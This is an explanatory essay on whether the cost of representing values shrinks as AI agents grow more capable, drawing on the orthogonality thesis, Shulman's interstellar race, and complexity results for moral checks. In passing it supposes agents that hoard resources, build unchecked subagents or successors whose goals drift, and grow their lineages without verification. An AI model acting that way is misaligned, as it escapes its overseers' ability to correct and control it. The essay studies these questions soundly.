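# Does the cost of representing values shrink as an AI agent grows more capable?

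## What it means for values to cost something

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to bring about some result. To pursue a particular result, it has to store something that specifies its goal, use it to choose actions, and keep it meaningful as its picture of the world changes. The cost of its values is the memory and computation this takes, and the question is whether that cost shrinks, as a fraction of everything the agent stores and computes, as the agent grows more capable. When agents compete, the resources one uses for its values are unavailable for growth or defence, so a rival whose values need fewer resources can gain ground without being more intelligent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, distinguishes this handicap, which comes from the content of the values, from the engineering problem of giving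 an AI system good values. He argues that the handicap could remain even if engineers solved that problem.

The usual picture of an agent has three parts. A world model represents how things are and predicts what actions will do. A planner searches through possible actions. A goal specification ranks the predicted results or rules some of them out. Suppose a delivery robot has two possible routes. Its world model predicts that one takes four minutes and crosses a playground, while the other takes nine minutes and avoids it. The goal specification determines whether saving five minutes is worth the risk to children. This specification may consist of code, network weights, written text or a second trained network that acts as a judge.

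In the essay *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge describes a fully factored design, in which an engineer could swap any one part without changing the rest. Millidge contrasts it with systems that learn a policy, a single network that turns situations into actions. Training blends the goal with everything else in such a network, so nobody can separate it out.

For either design, *more capable* needs a definition that does not depend on how the agent works inside. *General agents contain world models* (2025) rates an agent by the complexity of the goals it can handle and by how much more often it fails than the best possible agent. Better algorithms can improve both measures, but extra capability often comes with extra computation, which is easier to count.

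### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. An enormously intelligent system might, for example, do nothing but calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a strange goal does not make a system unintelligent.

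Two of his caveats are about cost. Complex motivations take up memory, so a very simple system might have no room for them. An agent also has to connect its motivations to its decisions to count as having them, which takes processing power.

Later writers split the thesis into a weak form and a strong form. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article written largely by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for the AI alignment website Arbital, gives both. The weak form is that for any achievable goal, there can be agents at any level of intelligence that pursue it. The strong form is that an intelligent agent faces no difficulty in pursuing a goal beyond the difficulty of achieving it.

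Arbital explains the strong form of the orthogonality thesis with a story about aliens who offer people a fortune for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble figuring out how to make a great many paperclips. According to strong orthogonality, an agent that pursues paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as the people working for the money. Goals that nobody could achieve for any amount of money, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, do not count against the claim.

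Only the strong form of the orthogonality thesis bears on cost. An agent that spent 99% of its computation on keeping its goal in place would still satisfy the weak form, since *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* is right that arguments from the variety of possible minds establish only theoretical possibility. Arbital also says it would count against the thesis if, for some goals, an agent had special difficulty ensuring that it kept pursuing the goal, or working out what kind of successor would pursue it too.

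Some critics reject the separation of intelligence from values that both forms assume. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence involves values from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This describes animals well, but it does not show that engineers could never build intelligence and values separately, and the orthogonality thesis requires only that some such design is possible. The objection does matter for measurement, because if an agent's goals shaped its knowledge, there may be no clear boundary between the computation it uses for values and the computation it uses for everything else.

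### Storage, per-decision and upkeep cost

Someone who decides to eat no animal products takes on three different expenses.

The first is storage cost, the space that the goal specification takes up. The vegan's goal needs very little, just one sentence and a list of less obvious animal products such as gelatine and casein. Bostrom observed that an agent might have reason to discard part of its values if storing or processing that part uses a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference.

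Per-decision cost is the computation an agent uses to apply its values each time it makes a choice. For a vegan in a supermarket, this is the work of reading the label on every packet. Even a one-line rule can require a lot of computation, because the amount depends on how many choices the rule affects and how hard each case is to judge.

Upkeep cost is the work of extending, translating and checking values as things change. A vegan who moves to Japan has to learn to read labels again, and one who is offered lab-grown meat has to decide what the rule against eating meat was for. Bostrom noted that an artificial agent may likewise need to rewrite its goals when it changes its ontology, the set of categories it uses to describe the world. In his talk, Carlsmith adds the work of preventing drift, which an agent can skip if it does not care what its successors value.

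An agent can often trade one of these costs for another. For example, after a few months most vegans stop reading labels and buy brands they know are vegan. This takes more memory but less thought while shopping, and they may buy something that isn't vegan if a manufacturer changes a recipe. So we can't conclude much from a low figure for one cost without checking the other two.

The cost of *achieving* a goal is separate from the cost of representing it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists several measures of a goal's complexity, including the length of its shortest description and the time and memory needed to reach it. Curing a disease is short to describe but very hard to achieve. The research required is ordinary work in service of the goal, and strong orthogonality allows for as much of that work as the goal needs.

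Some computation could be counted under either the world model or values. Suppose the delivery robot predicts where children are likely to be only because its values forbid running into them. Prediction is usually part of the world model, but it makes sense to count this prediction under values because a robot without the rule would not have made it. Much of the disagreement about per-decision cost is about how much prediction of this sort an agent has to do.

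### Measuring the size of a goal

A standard theoretical measure of storage is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces an object. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of 10,000 ones, which a program can print with a short loop. The digits of pi look random and go on forever, but a short program can generate them too. For a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the record itself.

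Kolmogorov complexity has two limitations. First, the exact number depends on the programming language, although switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the object. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore describe the theory as better suited to describing how complexity grows than to measuring a single object, which fits a question about growth. Second, no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. The length of any program that produces the object is only an upper limit, because a shorter program may exist.

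The conditional complexity of one thing given another is the length of the shortest program that produces the first when the second is already available. A modified family recipe might take a page to write out, but a cousin who has the original needs only "the same with half the sugar."

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. It measures how long a program has to be to reach a given score on a task, first from nothing and then with access to a trained model's weights. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to get strong performance out of models with billions of parameters. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the figure doesn't measure values, but it does show how far apart a task's complexity with and without a trained model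 can be.

These measures allow a more exact statement of strong orthogonality. In the essay *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor reads it as the claim that the complexity of an agent's code is roughly the complexity of its intelligence, plus the complexity of its goal specification, plus a constant. Taylor thinks this is false, partly because values that reuse parts of an agent's mental machinery take fewer bits to describe than values that do not, so some goals suit a given mind better than others. In the terms used here, a goal adds its conditional complexity given the rest of the agent, which can be far less than its complexity on its own.

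None of this measures running time. Arbital's *Complexity of value* describes a hypothetical, very small program that identifies human values by simulating whole evolutionary histories, billions of species at a time, until it finds a species that ended up like humanity. The program would need almost no storage but an absurd amount of computation. Anyone who argues that values take few resources to represent because their description is short has to account for this case.

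### A test for whether the share shrinks

If an agent spends *v* computation per decision on values and *p* on everything else, the share spent on values is *v*/(*v* + *p*). Suppose that as the agent grows, *v* rises in proportion to *p* raised to some power *a*. If *a* is below 1, *v* grows more slowly than *p*, so the share shrinks towards zero. The share stays constant if *a* is 1 and rises towards 100% if *a* is above 1.

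Take an agent with *v* = 1 and *p* = 100, whose value share is about 1%, and raise *p* ten-thousandfold to 1,000,000.

| Exponent *a* | *v* after growth | Value share after growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | about 0.0001% |
| 0.5 | 100 | about 0.01% |
| 1 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| 1.2 | about 63,000 | about 6% |

In the second row, the share has fallen a hundredfold even though the agent now devotes a hundred times as much to values as before. People who argue that values become negligible usually mean the share, and people who argue that values get more demanding often mean the total amount, so both can be right about the same agent.

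The share changes slowly when the exponent is close to 1. With *a* at 0.9, the same ten-thousandfold growth lowers the share only from 1% to about 0.4%. With *a* at 1.2, *p* would have to grow ten-billion-fold before values took up half of the agent's computation. The limit may be far beyond any agent that anyone will build.

The same arithmetic applies to storage, with bits in place of computation, and to upkeep, if it is spread over the decisions it serves. For example, a revision that takes a million operations and lasts for a million decisions adds one operation to each decision.

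In the comments under Arbital's article, Yudkowsky proposed counting orthogonality as true if a paperclip maximiser could think, say, 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had assumed a stricter standard, that efficiency must approach 100% as the system becomes more sophisticated. The exponent matters because a value share that stays at 1% forever would meet Yudkowsky's standard but not Christiano's, which requires *a* to be below 1.

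Christiano also estimated how a constant loss would affect a race between two projects to develop the most powerful AI. If luck commonly raises or lowers a project's productivity by a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. He called such a loss regrettable but far from catastrophic. However, the estimate is for a single contest, and he added that the handicap matters more over a longer period, as the luck averages out.

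### Four views

Four views imply different numbers for *a*. On the first view, a goal specification stays about the same size while everything around it grows, so *a* is near 0. On the second, an agent has to apply its values at every decision, so representing them takes more resources as decisions become more numerous and intricate. On the third, the specification itself has to grow, because a more capable agent can do things, and recognise kinds of things, that its original values never covered. On the fourth, an agent that already knows a great deal about the world needs only a few more bits to pick out what it should value, so its values take less information to specify as it grows more capable.

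## The case that a fixed specification becomes negligible

An agent can learn more physics, build better factories and travel further without changing its goal. It needs more storage for all of that, but its record of what the factories are for need not get longer. The first of the four views therefore puts *a* near 0.

### Two civilisations racing to the stars

Carl Shulman (2012), in *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, quantified this idea. He imagined two advanced civilisations that start near each other and begin settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. If the Locusts had an advantage that kept growing, they would end up with almost everything, but Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would spread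 almost exactly as fast.

Both civilisations would use von Neumann probes, machines that fly to a star, build copies of themselves from the material there and send the copies onward. Each probe needs an AI system to run it, astronomical records to navigate by and enough technical knowledge to build a factory from raw rock. Shulman guessed all this might take many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). A Eudaimonian probe also carries directives to eventually produce welfare, which he suggested might add one part in a billion to its storage. For a one-exabyte probe, that is a gigabyte, or roughly half a million pages of plain text.

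Engines, fuel, shielding and construction equipment could outweigh the probe's data storage by orders of magnitude, so Shulman suggested that the directives might slow travel by only about a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, about a four-hundredth of the distance from the Sun to the nearest star. The uneven spacing of stars, meteorite impacts and supernovae would all make more difference. Nobody has designed such a probe, so these figures are guesses, but the delay would still be negligible if they were wrong by a large factor.

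A speed disadvantage of one part in a trillion would be negligible because the universe is expanding. More distant galaxies recede faster, so probes can only ever reach those within a few billion light years, and the gap between the two civilisations would stay tiny over that distance. It would matter only if they could keep travelling much further. If they started ten light years apart, the Eudaimonians would fall ten light years behind after ten trillion light years of travel. After a trillion trillion light years, the Locusts would have surrounded them and taken virtually all the resources.

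This part of the argument would work even if the value share never shrank, because a small enough constant loss does no harm in a race of limited length.

### Competing first and spending later

The Eudaimonians need few resources to carry their directives, but whole star systems to act on them. Shulman proposed that they expand at close to maximum speed until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then use their resources to create happy lives. Until then they would act like the Locusts, because an agent that wants resources for a later purpose has the same reason to gather them as an agent that wants only resources. This is the deferral argument, and later writers call the idea behind it the strategy-stealing assumption.

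Shulman was answering a more pessimistic line of thought from Robin Hanson. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson argued that if nothing travels faster than light, natural selection may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he described a future in which technology has stopped improving and almost everyone has the same technology. In that future, colonists who spend resources on luxuries fall behind, and those left at the leading edge put nearly everything into growth and travel.

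Shulman accepted that such a race could be very wasteful. Colonists might, for example, take apart whole solar systems to build rockets with a one in ten trillion chance of reaching the frontier. The Eudaimonians would join in as long as faster expansion won more resources for happy lives than it used up. They would stop as the accessible universe filled and there was less left to win, while the Locusts would go on using resources for ever smaller gains in speed. The two strategies would therefore differ mainly towards the end.

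In a comment under the post, Hanson agreed that this could work for a patient civilisation that held a large part of the initial frontier. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use a star's resources only once that star was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He warned that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. His reply holds for the resources a probe needs to run, because a rule about when to stop takes little space and the probe rarely has to apply it. But it assumes that engineers can build a machine that behaves like a Locust for billions of years and then reliably stops.

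According to Hanson, colonists who fall behind in an intense race do best by taking big risks to get back to the front, and those who give up too easily leave few descendants there. A Eudaimonian colony would also have to judge when its chances of catching up had become too small to be worth the resources.

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, credits Shulman with the earliest version of the deferral argument he knows of, and names two conditions for it. Groups that turn to their own values have to be safe from attack by groups that don't, and people may have to give up consumption now for benefits in the far future. Assadi considers both uncertain. Hanson assumes the first condition holds, since in his model even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invasion would take. One commenter on Shulman's post worried that colonies might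 have to put everything into attack and defence. Shulman conceded that the need for defence could spoil very slow plans, such as using a star system's energy over trillions of years to get more computation from it at lower temperatures. But a colony under threat could still use its resources quickly, so it would gain less from waiting but wouldn't lose everything.

The race might also never happen. Brian Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) leaves open whether competition or the decisions of a unified government will shape the future. A government that controlled expansion could ban Locusts, and then a small handicap would hardly matter.

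### One more step in a long plan

An agent that puts off pursuing its goal still has to keep track of that goal while it plans. This suggests an objection to orthogonality: an agent that wants resources for their own sake should be much better at getting them than one that wants them for something else, so the most capable agents will all want resources for their own sake. Yudkowsky answers this objection in Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*.

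His example is an agent that wants paperclips. It needs matter to make them, exploration to find the matter, and interstellar probes to explore. Ten levels of subgoals down, it is gathering materials for a probe in one place. At level twenty it is laying rails for a cart of titanium, and at level twenty-five it is moving a controller upward. At every level it has to choose a method that doesn't undermine the goals above. For example, it must not collect matter in a way that makes the matter useless for paperclips.

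A hoarder needs almost the same chain, because it also has to build probes, lay rails and keep the rails out of the probes' way. Any competent agent does this constantly. Yudkowsky points out that an agent that couldn't do it would be unable to build a factory, or even to cross a room without tangling its limbs. The paperclip maximiser has one more target at the top. If every level took equal work, one target on top of twenty-five levels would add 4% to the work, and one on top of a thousand would add 0.1%, so its share would shrink as plans got longer.

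The real figure could be lower, because most steps don't require the agent to think about its final goal. An efficient planner can work out how to lay rails without considering what the titanium is for. Yudkowsky makes an exception for searches broad enough to include drastic options. If the planner could get the rails laid by building an independent superintelligence that wants only to lay rails, it has to check what would happen afterwards. He expects the great majority of choices to need no such check. When a choice does need one, checking for "makes paperclips" should be about as hard as checking for "hoards resources."

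He also compares the hoarder to a badly designed chess program. A programmer could give a chess engine separate goals, such as protecting the queen and controlling the centre, each pursued regardless of the consequences, and let them compete to choose the move. The best programs look for the move that makes winning most likely and protect the queen only when that helps. Pursuing an intermediate goal for its own sake is no advantage in chess and can be a handicap.

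This argument is persuasive about planning towards a result, but it covers only part of what people usually mean by values. "Make paperclips" describes only an end state, whereas many human values also restrict how someone may reach one.

### Adding up code length

Strong orthogonality has a similar implication for storage, on the additive reading that Jessica Taylor gives it:

length of agent ≈ length of intelligence + length of goal + constant

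The constant covers whatever connects the goal to the planner. Suppose, for illustration, that a goal takes a million bits. If the intelligence takes a billion bits, the goal makes up about 0.1% of the agent. If the intelligence grows to a trillion bits and the goal stays the same size, the goal's share falls to about 0.0001%.

The share shrinks in this way even if the sum is only an upper limit. That limit holds because an engineer with a planner that accepts any goal can always write the goal out in full and attach it. Taylor's objection about values that reuse an agent's mental machinery counts against strong orthogonality as an exact equation, but reuse only reduces the information needed to add those values, so it doesn't stop the share from shrinking.

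It is less certain that the best planners will accept any goal. Arbital gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for a general-purpose agent that can pursue only goals defined directly on its sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would not be easy to give AIXI-tl the goal of creating diamonds in the outside world. Researchers have also described agents that can be given any goal and can reason about themselves while keeping that goal. As of early 2017, the latest of these designs needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. These designs show that a planner can accept any goal, but no practical agent could work that way.

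Under the formula, the share also shrinks only if the intelligence takes more bits as it improves. A chess program on a faster computer plays better with no extra code, so its goal takes up the same fraction of the program as before. Shulman's probes avoid this problem because he counts their vast stores of knowledge as well as their programs.

### What the specification has to be like

The full case depends on four premises: the specification is small, its size is fixed, it can stay inactive until the agent needs it, and the agent can copy it without error.

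A commenter under Shulman's post challenged the assumption about size, arguing that rich, happy lives full of interest probably take more to specify than hedonium, a hypothetical material that produces as much pleasure as possible. Another commenter asked who would win if the Eudaimonians raced utilitarians who wanted to convert the universe into something like it. On Shulman's figures, the extra length would hardly matter. Directives a thousand times longer would slow the probes by a billionth, leaving them 10 light years behind after a journey of 10 billion light years.

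The first commenter also expected rich lives to be less efficient to produce than hedonium. The Eudaimonians would face that inefficiency after the race, when they were achieving their goal. A more serious worry was that a settled population might start to evolve again and end up with more misery than happiness. To prevent this, the directives would have to keep governing what people became long after the probes had landed. Shulman's estimate leaves out the resources this upkeep would take.

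Shulman suggested keeping the specification at a fixed size by directing a probe to obey further orders sent out behind the frontier. That instruction stays the same length however long the orders are. In the comments under Arbital's article on orthogonality, Christiano considered a similar goal, wanting whatever is written in a particular envelope. He noted that even this might take more space than the simplest possible goals, so a small loss could remain. The probe would also need a way to tell real orders from forgeries.

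### Copying without error

Living things make significant errors every time they reproduce. Shulman argued that computers can avoid nearly all such errors by comparing several copies of the same data and using error-correcting codes. Suppose each stored bit has a one in a million chance of flipping between checks, independently of the others. If a probe keeps five copies and uses the majority value for each bit, a bit ends up wrong only when at least three of its copies flip, which has a chance of about one in a hundred thousand trillion. For a gigabyte of directives, the chance of any error is less than one in ten million per check. Keeping five copies would raise the directives' share of storage from one part in a billion to about five parts in a billion.

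Hanson was less sure about this in a 1998 mailing-list message. He found it plausible that mutant probes would settle down behind the pioneers, as had been suggested, but thought it unclear how much such probes would mutate. The commenter who raised hedonium also worried that mutants without the goal of creating happiness would outcompete the rest. But if the directives slow a probe by only a trillionth, a mutant that loses them would be only a trillionth faster, so selection in its favour would be extremely weak.

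Assadi adds that AI systems need not age or die, and that people might be able to restore an earlier state of a system whose goals had drifted. These methods all preserve the data exactly, which is enough for a probe that builds identical copies of itself, but a probe that designs a better successor must also verify that the new design still pursues the old goal.

### Lying idle until needed

In comments under Arbital's article, Christiano gave a reason to doubt that an agent can do most of its work without reference to its values. He imagined a system that gives only 0.0000001% of its storage and internal communication to its goals, the same as Shulman's one part in a billion. Goals that take up so little of a system can shape its behaviour only on a large scale, so everything on a smaller scale has to be generic work that would suit any goal. Mining an asteroid may well be generic in this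 way. But Christiano thought behaviour might have to reflect the goal at some level of organisation, in which case agents with more complex goals would always have to do at least slightly more work.

The Eudaimonians' values might affect that smaller-scale work. A commenter under Shulman's post asked whether the probes might be sentient, so that running out of energy would feel like starving to death. Shulman replied that probes would consist mostly of propulsion, fuel and shielding, with less room for computation, and that his conclusions would hardly change even if their control programs had about the worst experiences possible. This answer suits a civilisation that adds up happiness and suffering, because it can accept some suffering during the race in return for far more happiness later. A civilisation with a hard constraint against creating minds that suffer could not accept this, and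 would have to check that its probes could not suffer, both before launch and whenever a probe rewrote its own software.

Yudkowsky discusses almost the same check in Arbital's article on instrumental goals. He supposes that an agent which wants people to flourish might have to make sure, everywhere in its plans, that none of its own computations are sentient, and that this might take 5% more computation. He argues that the agent should accept this, because a more efficient subagent that hoarded resources and never gave them back would be worse than useless to it. This argument applies to what the agent should build, but a rival that wants only to hoard could skip the check. If the extra computation slowed the Eudaimonians' probes by 5%, they would be 500 million light years behind by the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years.

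## The case that values are paid for at every decision

An agent can defer a goal about final outcomes, but not hard constraints, which are rules that exclude an action or outcome whatever the gain, because they limit how it acts now. For example, an agent that wants to fill the universe with happy lives can put that goal aside while it travels, but one that must never create a suffering mind has to obey that rule throughout the journey.

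Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, formalize this difference. They treat a plan as a list of actions that leads to a final state, and give every action and every fact a moral value. Under their utilitarian principle, only the final state matters, so an action that makes things worse for a while is acceptable if it leads to the best result available. Under their deontological principle, every action must have a value of at least zero, so a single action with a negative value rules out a plan of a thousand steps, however well it ends.

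An engineer can rewrite a rule about steps as a goal about the final state. Lindner and colleagues do this by adding a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and then stays true. The agent aims for a final state in which that fact is false, but it still has to avoid harm at every step.

Computation that an agent repeats at every decision can still become a negligible share of its total. Suppose the delivery robot chooses a route and then uses 100 operations to check it against a list of forbidden streets. If choosing the route takes 10,000 operations, the check is about 1% of the work. If a later model uses 100 million operations to choose, the check still takes only 100, or 0.0001% of the work, so *a* is 0. Now suppose the robot checks every route it considers, and each route takes 10,000 operations to predict and 100 to check. The checks take about 1% of its computation whether it considers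 ten routes or a million, so *a* is 1.

Anyone who argues that values will keep taking up a significant share of an agent's computation therefore has to show that the computation they require at each decision grows about as fast as the rest of the agent's thinking.

### Planning afresh or acting from training

Millidge's argument in *Orthogonality is expensive* is about orthogonality at runtime, which means that a single agent can switch between arbitrary goals while it is operating. Millidge distinguishes this from orthogonality in design, which means that engineers can build an agent for any goal.

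A fully factored planner has this flexibility because an engineer can swap its reward function, the part that scores predicted results. But the planner has to re-evaluate its options at every step, which takes a lot of computation.

A trained policy avoids most of this work because it has already learned which actions earn high reward and can produce one directly. But its goal is built in, so a policy that works well for one reward function may work very badly for another. Some systems also lose knowledge this way. In Millidge's example, early deep Q-learning, the network learned only the features of the world that affected its reward and could not recover the rest.

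On this account, a fully flexible agent is less efficient because it has to keep information that its present goal doesn't need and give up shortcuts that would work only for that goal. Millidge expects designers to settle for a mix of flexibility and efficiency, as humans and current deep learning systems do. The essay gives no figures for how much efficiency they would gain by giving up a little flexibility, and the question remains open.

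Commenters replied that the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, not how many resources they need. Millidge agreed that the property needed another name and suggested "well factoredness." The weak form of the thesis survives his objection because it allows a goal to require a lot of resources. The strong form may survive too, because engineers could train a separate policy for each goal, and these policies might all be equally efficient.

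Millidge's argument is therefore mainly about the computation an agent needs to be able to change its goals. A paperclip maximiser with a permanent goal can build that goal into a policy, just as a resource hoarder can. If both use planners instead, both have to predict and search, and only the computation spent scoring results is due to values. If scoring each result takes a fixed amount of computation, scoring's share of the total stays constant as the agent considers more results and falls as it predicts each one in more detail.

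The argument matters more for an agent whose values may need correction. If people want to be able to revise its goals, the agent must either keep some of the flexibility that a rival with one permanent goal can give up, or go through more training after each revision. Whether this disadvantage shrinks with capability depends on the trade-off that Millidge does not resolve.

### How hard it is to evaluate a plan

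Training can prepare an agent for familiar situations, but in an unfamiliar one the agent may have to work out whether a plan is acceptable. Computational complexity theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size *n*, such as *n*², and intractable if it grows faster, for example as 2ⁿ.

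*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) starts with an agent that can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly gives the moral value of any plan's outcome. If the agent has ten possible actions and can take only one, it needs ten questions to find the best. If it can combine actions, there are 1,023 possible plans, or 9,864,100 if the order of actions matters. As the number of available actions increases, the number of plans grows exponentially if order doesn't matter and even faster if it does.

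Without the oracle, the agent also has to predict outcomes. One standard method uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of how some events make others more or less likely. Stenseke notes that calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network is intractable, under the standard assumption that a well-known class of hard problems has no fast solution. Finding the best course of action over unlimited time in a partly hidden world is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can do it in every case. Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible.

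Most of these difficulties also arise for goals that have nothing to do with morality. An agent that wants as much titanium as possible also has to predict the effects of its actions and choose among combinations of them. *Longtermism and Computational Complexity* argues that working out which long-term risks to prevent may be intractable for finite agents, but a titanium-hoarding agent that planned equally far ahead would have a similar problem.

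Checking a plan that an agent already has comes closer to isolating the cost of values. Lindner and colleagues analysed this task for an agent that is given its starting state, the exact effect of every action, the timing of every outside event, and the moral value of every action and fact. Even with all this information, some moral principles are hard to apply.

| Principle | A plan is acceptable if | Worst-case difficulty of checking |
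|---|---|---|
| Deontological | no action in it is bad in itself | proportional to the plan's length |
| Do no harm | leaving out some of its actions would not have prevented any harm present at the end | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | no harm present at the end was a means to the agent's goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | no action is bad in itself, the agent aims at something good and nothing bad, no harm is a means, and good outweighs bad | co-NP-complete |
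| Asimov's first law | no other plan would have prevented any harm present at the end | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarian | no other plan would have led to a better final state | PSPACE-complete |

The do-no-harm principle is hard to check because actions can cause harm in combination. Suppose a robot opens two gates, and a dog escapes onto a road if either is open. Keeping only one gate shut would not have kept the dog in, but keeping both shut would. The agent may therefore have to consider every set of actions it could have left out. A 20-step plan has about a million such sets, and a 40-step plan about a trillion.

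"Co-NP-complete" here means that it is easy to check whether a particular set of omissions would have prevented the harm, but nobody knows a tractable method that always finds such a set or shows that none exists. Most computer scientists believe there is no such method. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. To apply the utilitarian principle or Asimov's law, the agent has to consider every other plan it could have followed. Lindner and colleagues proved that this is as hard in the worst case as planning itself.

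So an agent that could solve every planning problem quickly could also make all of these checks quickly. A realistic agent is more likely to plan using rules of thumb that usually work. If it then checked a plan exactly, the check could take far longer than finding the plan. In the worst case, the computation used for values would grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and the value share would approach 100%.

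### What a simple rule leaves out

The table seems to show that rules about actions take little computation and principles about consequences take a lot, but Reynolds (2005), in the earlier *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found that consequentialism and deontology belong to equivalent complexity classes, and that hedonism is less complex than either. Stenseke and Balkenius write in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* that Reynolds's analysis puts consequentialism and deontology at exponential time in the worst case.

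Results like these depend on how much of the moral problem the model leaves for the agent to solve. In Lindner and colleagues' model, someone has already labelled each action as good, bad or neutral, so the agent only has to read the labels. Stenseke makes a similar point about rules of the form "in situation X, do Y." An agent can apply such a rule in a fixed number of steps if it has stored a response for every possible situation. But it also has to recognise X correctly, and Y has to be the right response every time. The rule is quick to apply because someone has already collected that knowledge.

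A broad rule also requires more work from a machine that can do more. In high-speed traffic, a self-driving car can treat "do not harm others" largely as avoiding collisions. A social robot in a classroom could harm people in many more ways, and may not recognise all of them. A machine that does nothing could follow the same rule without effort. Stenseke therefore argues that the complexity of following such a rule is proportional to the set of actions available to the agent.

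A short rule can also take more computation to apply when an agent's actions affect more people. Stenseke considers a version of the Golden Rule in which an agent checks each possible action against its own preferences. With two actions and five preferences, this takes ten computations. If the agent has to consider the preferences of all 8 billion people alive in 2022, it takes 80 billion, even if the agent already knows what everyone wants. If the number of people affected grew in proportion to the rest of the agent's computation, *a* would be 1. If the agent used most of its extra computation to think harder about decisions that affect the same people, *a* would be closer to 0.

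### Why the worst case does not fix the usual cost

A problem can be intractable in general even if most of the cases that arise in practice are easy. One of the best-known hard problems, satisfiability, is to determine whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables can satisfy a list of conditions. In lecture slides, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi observes that industrial examples with millions of conditions can be quite easy. The hard cases tend to lie between the extremes, because a solution is usually easy to find when there are few conditions, and a contradiction usually turns up quickly when there are too many.

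Checking for harm could be similar. If only ten steps in a thousand-step delivery could affect whether the dog escapes, the robot needs to consider 1,024 sets of omissions instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The amount of computation would then depend on how many steps interact to cause harm, and that number might grow much more slowly than the plan. Stenseke notes that some intractable problems are manageable when the exponential growth comes from only one part of the input and that part stays small.

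An agent could also use a cautious approximation, such as rejecting any plan it cannot clear within a fixed time. This would cap the computation it spends on checking, but the agent would have to give up some harmless and profitable plans. It would still be at a disadvantage against a rival without the rule, although less of that disadvantage would come from extra computation.

An agent can also store the results of earlier deliberation, which is one way of compiling values. Stenseke and Balkenius tested this in a simulation with ten situations, each offering several actions. One algorithm tried every action and then compared the values of their consequences again at each decision. Another did the same until it found the best action for a situation, then saved that action as a rule. Both learned to choose the best actions, but the second used a twentieth of the resources that the first did.

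The saving was large because the same ten situations kept recurring with the same consequences. An agent that kept meeting new situations would have fewer chances to reuse its rules. Stenseke and Balkenius also suggest that the computation used for ethics might be insignificant in a real system. For example, a self-driving car with specialised sensors and extensive training might need very little extra computation to decide what to avoid hitting. Their simulation did not test this, but the possibility is a good reason not to use the theoretical difficulty of a moral problem to estimate how much of a working machine's computation goes to values.

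### Making sure that successors share the goal

The deferral argument assumes that an agent can, using few resources, ensure that its future self and its successors will share its values until it is ready to pursue them. But some agents have less need to do this. An agent that wants happy lives has to verify that each new design will still want them, while an agent that wants its successors to have power, whatever they value, can skip that check. The second agent can also copy itself more freely and experiment with designs that it doesn't fully understand. If this advantage lasts, competition will continue to favour some values over others, however patient the agents are.

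The same problem can arise without a new design. Learning from experience might change an agent's goals, so the agent has to watch for such changes or avoid experiences that could cause them. Some people likewise donate money while they are young because they fear they will later lose the desire to give.

Even an exact copy of the goal specification could lead to different behaviour if the successor has a new planner or world model. A trained policy may have no separate specification to copy. So although building a goal into a policy reduces the computation each decision needs, it can make successors harder to verify.

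Few agents could avoid verification altogether. An agent that wants resources for itself has to make sure that its successors won't keep them. Even an agent that doesn't care what its successors value has to test whether they work. Successors that differ from their parent may also stop trying to spread, so an agent that takes more care will leave more descendants like itself. The level of care that does best in competition may therefore be somewhere between none and the maximum.

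How fast this upkeep grows depends on what verification involves. If the agent has to inspect every part of a successor, the work might grow in proportion to the successor's size. If design work grew at the same rate, *a* would be about 1. If the agent had to inspect every pair of parts for unexpected interactions, verification would grow with the square of the size, and *a* would be about 2. But if it could prove once that a whole family of designs preserves its goal, each new member might need little further checking, and *a* could be close to 0. We do not know which of these would hold for very capable agents.

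Even if verification takes a constant share of redesign time, it could be a serious handicap while agents are improving quickly. Suppose each redesign doubles an agent's resources. A careless lineage takes ten months per redesign, and a careful one takes eleven because it spends a month on verification. After 110 months, the careless lineage has completed eleven redesigns and the careful one ten, so the careless lineage has twice the resources. After 1,100 months, or about 92 years, it is ten redesigns ahead and has about a thousand times the resources.

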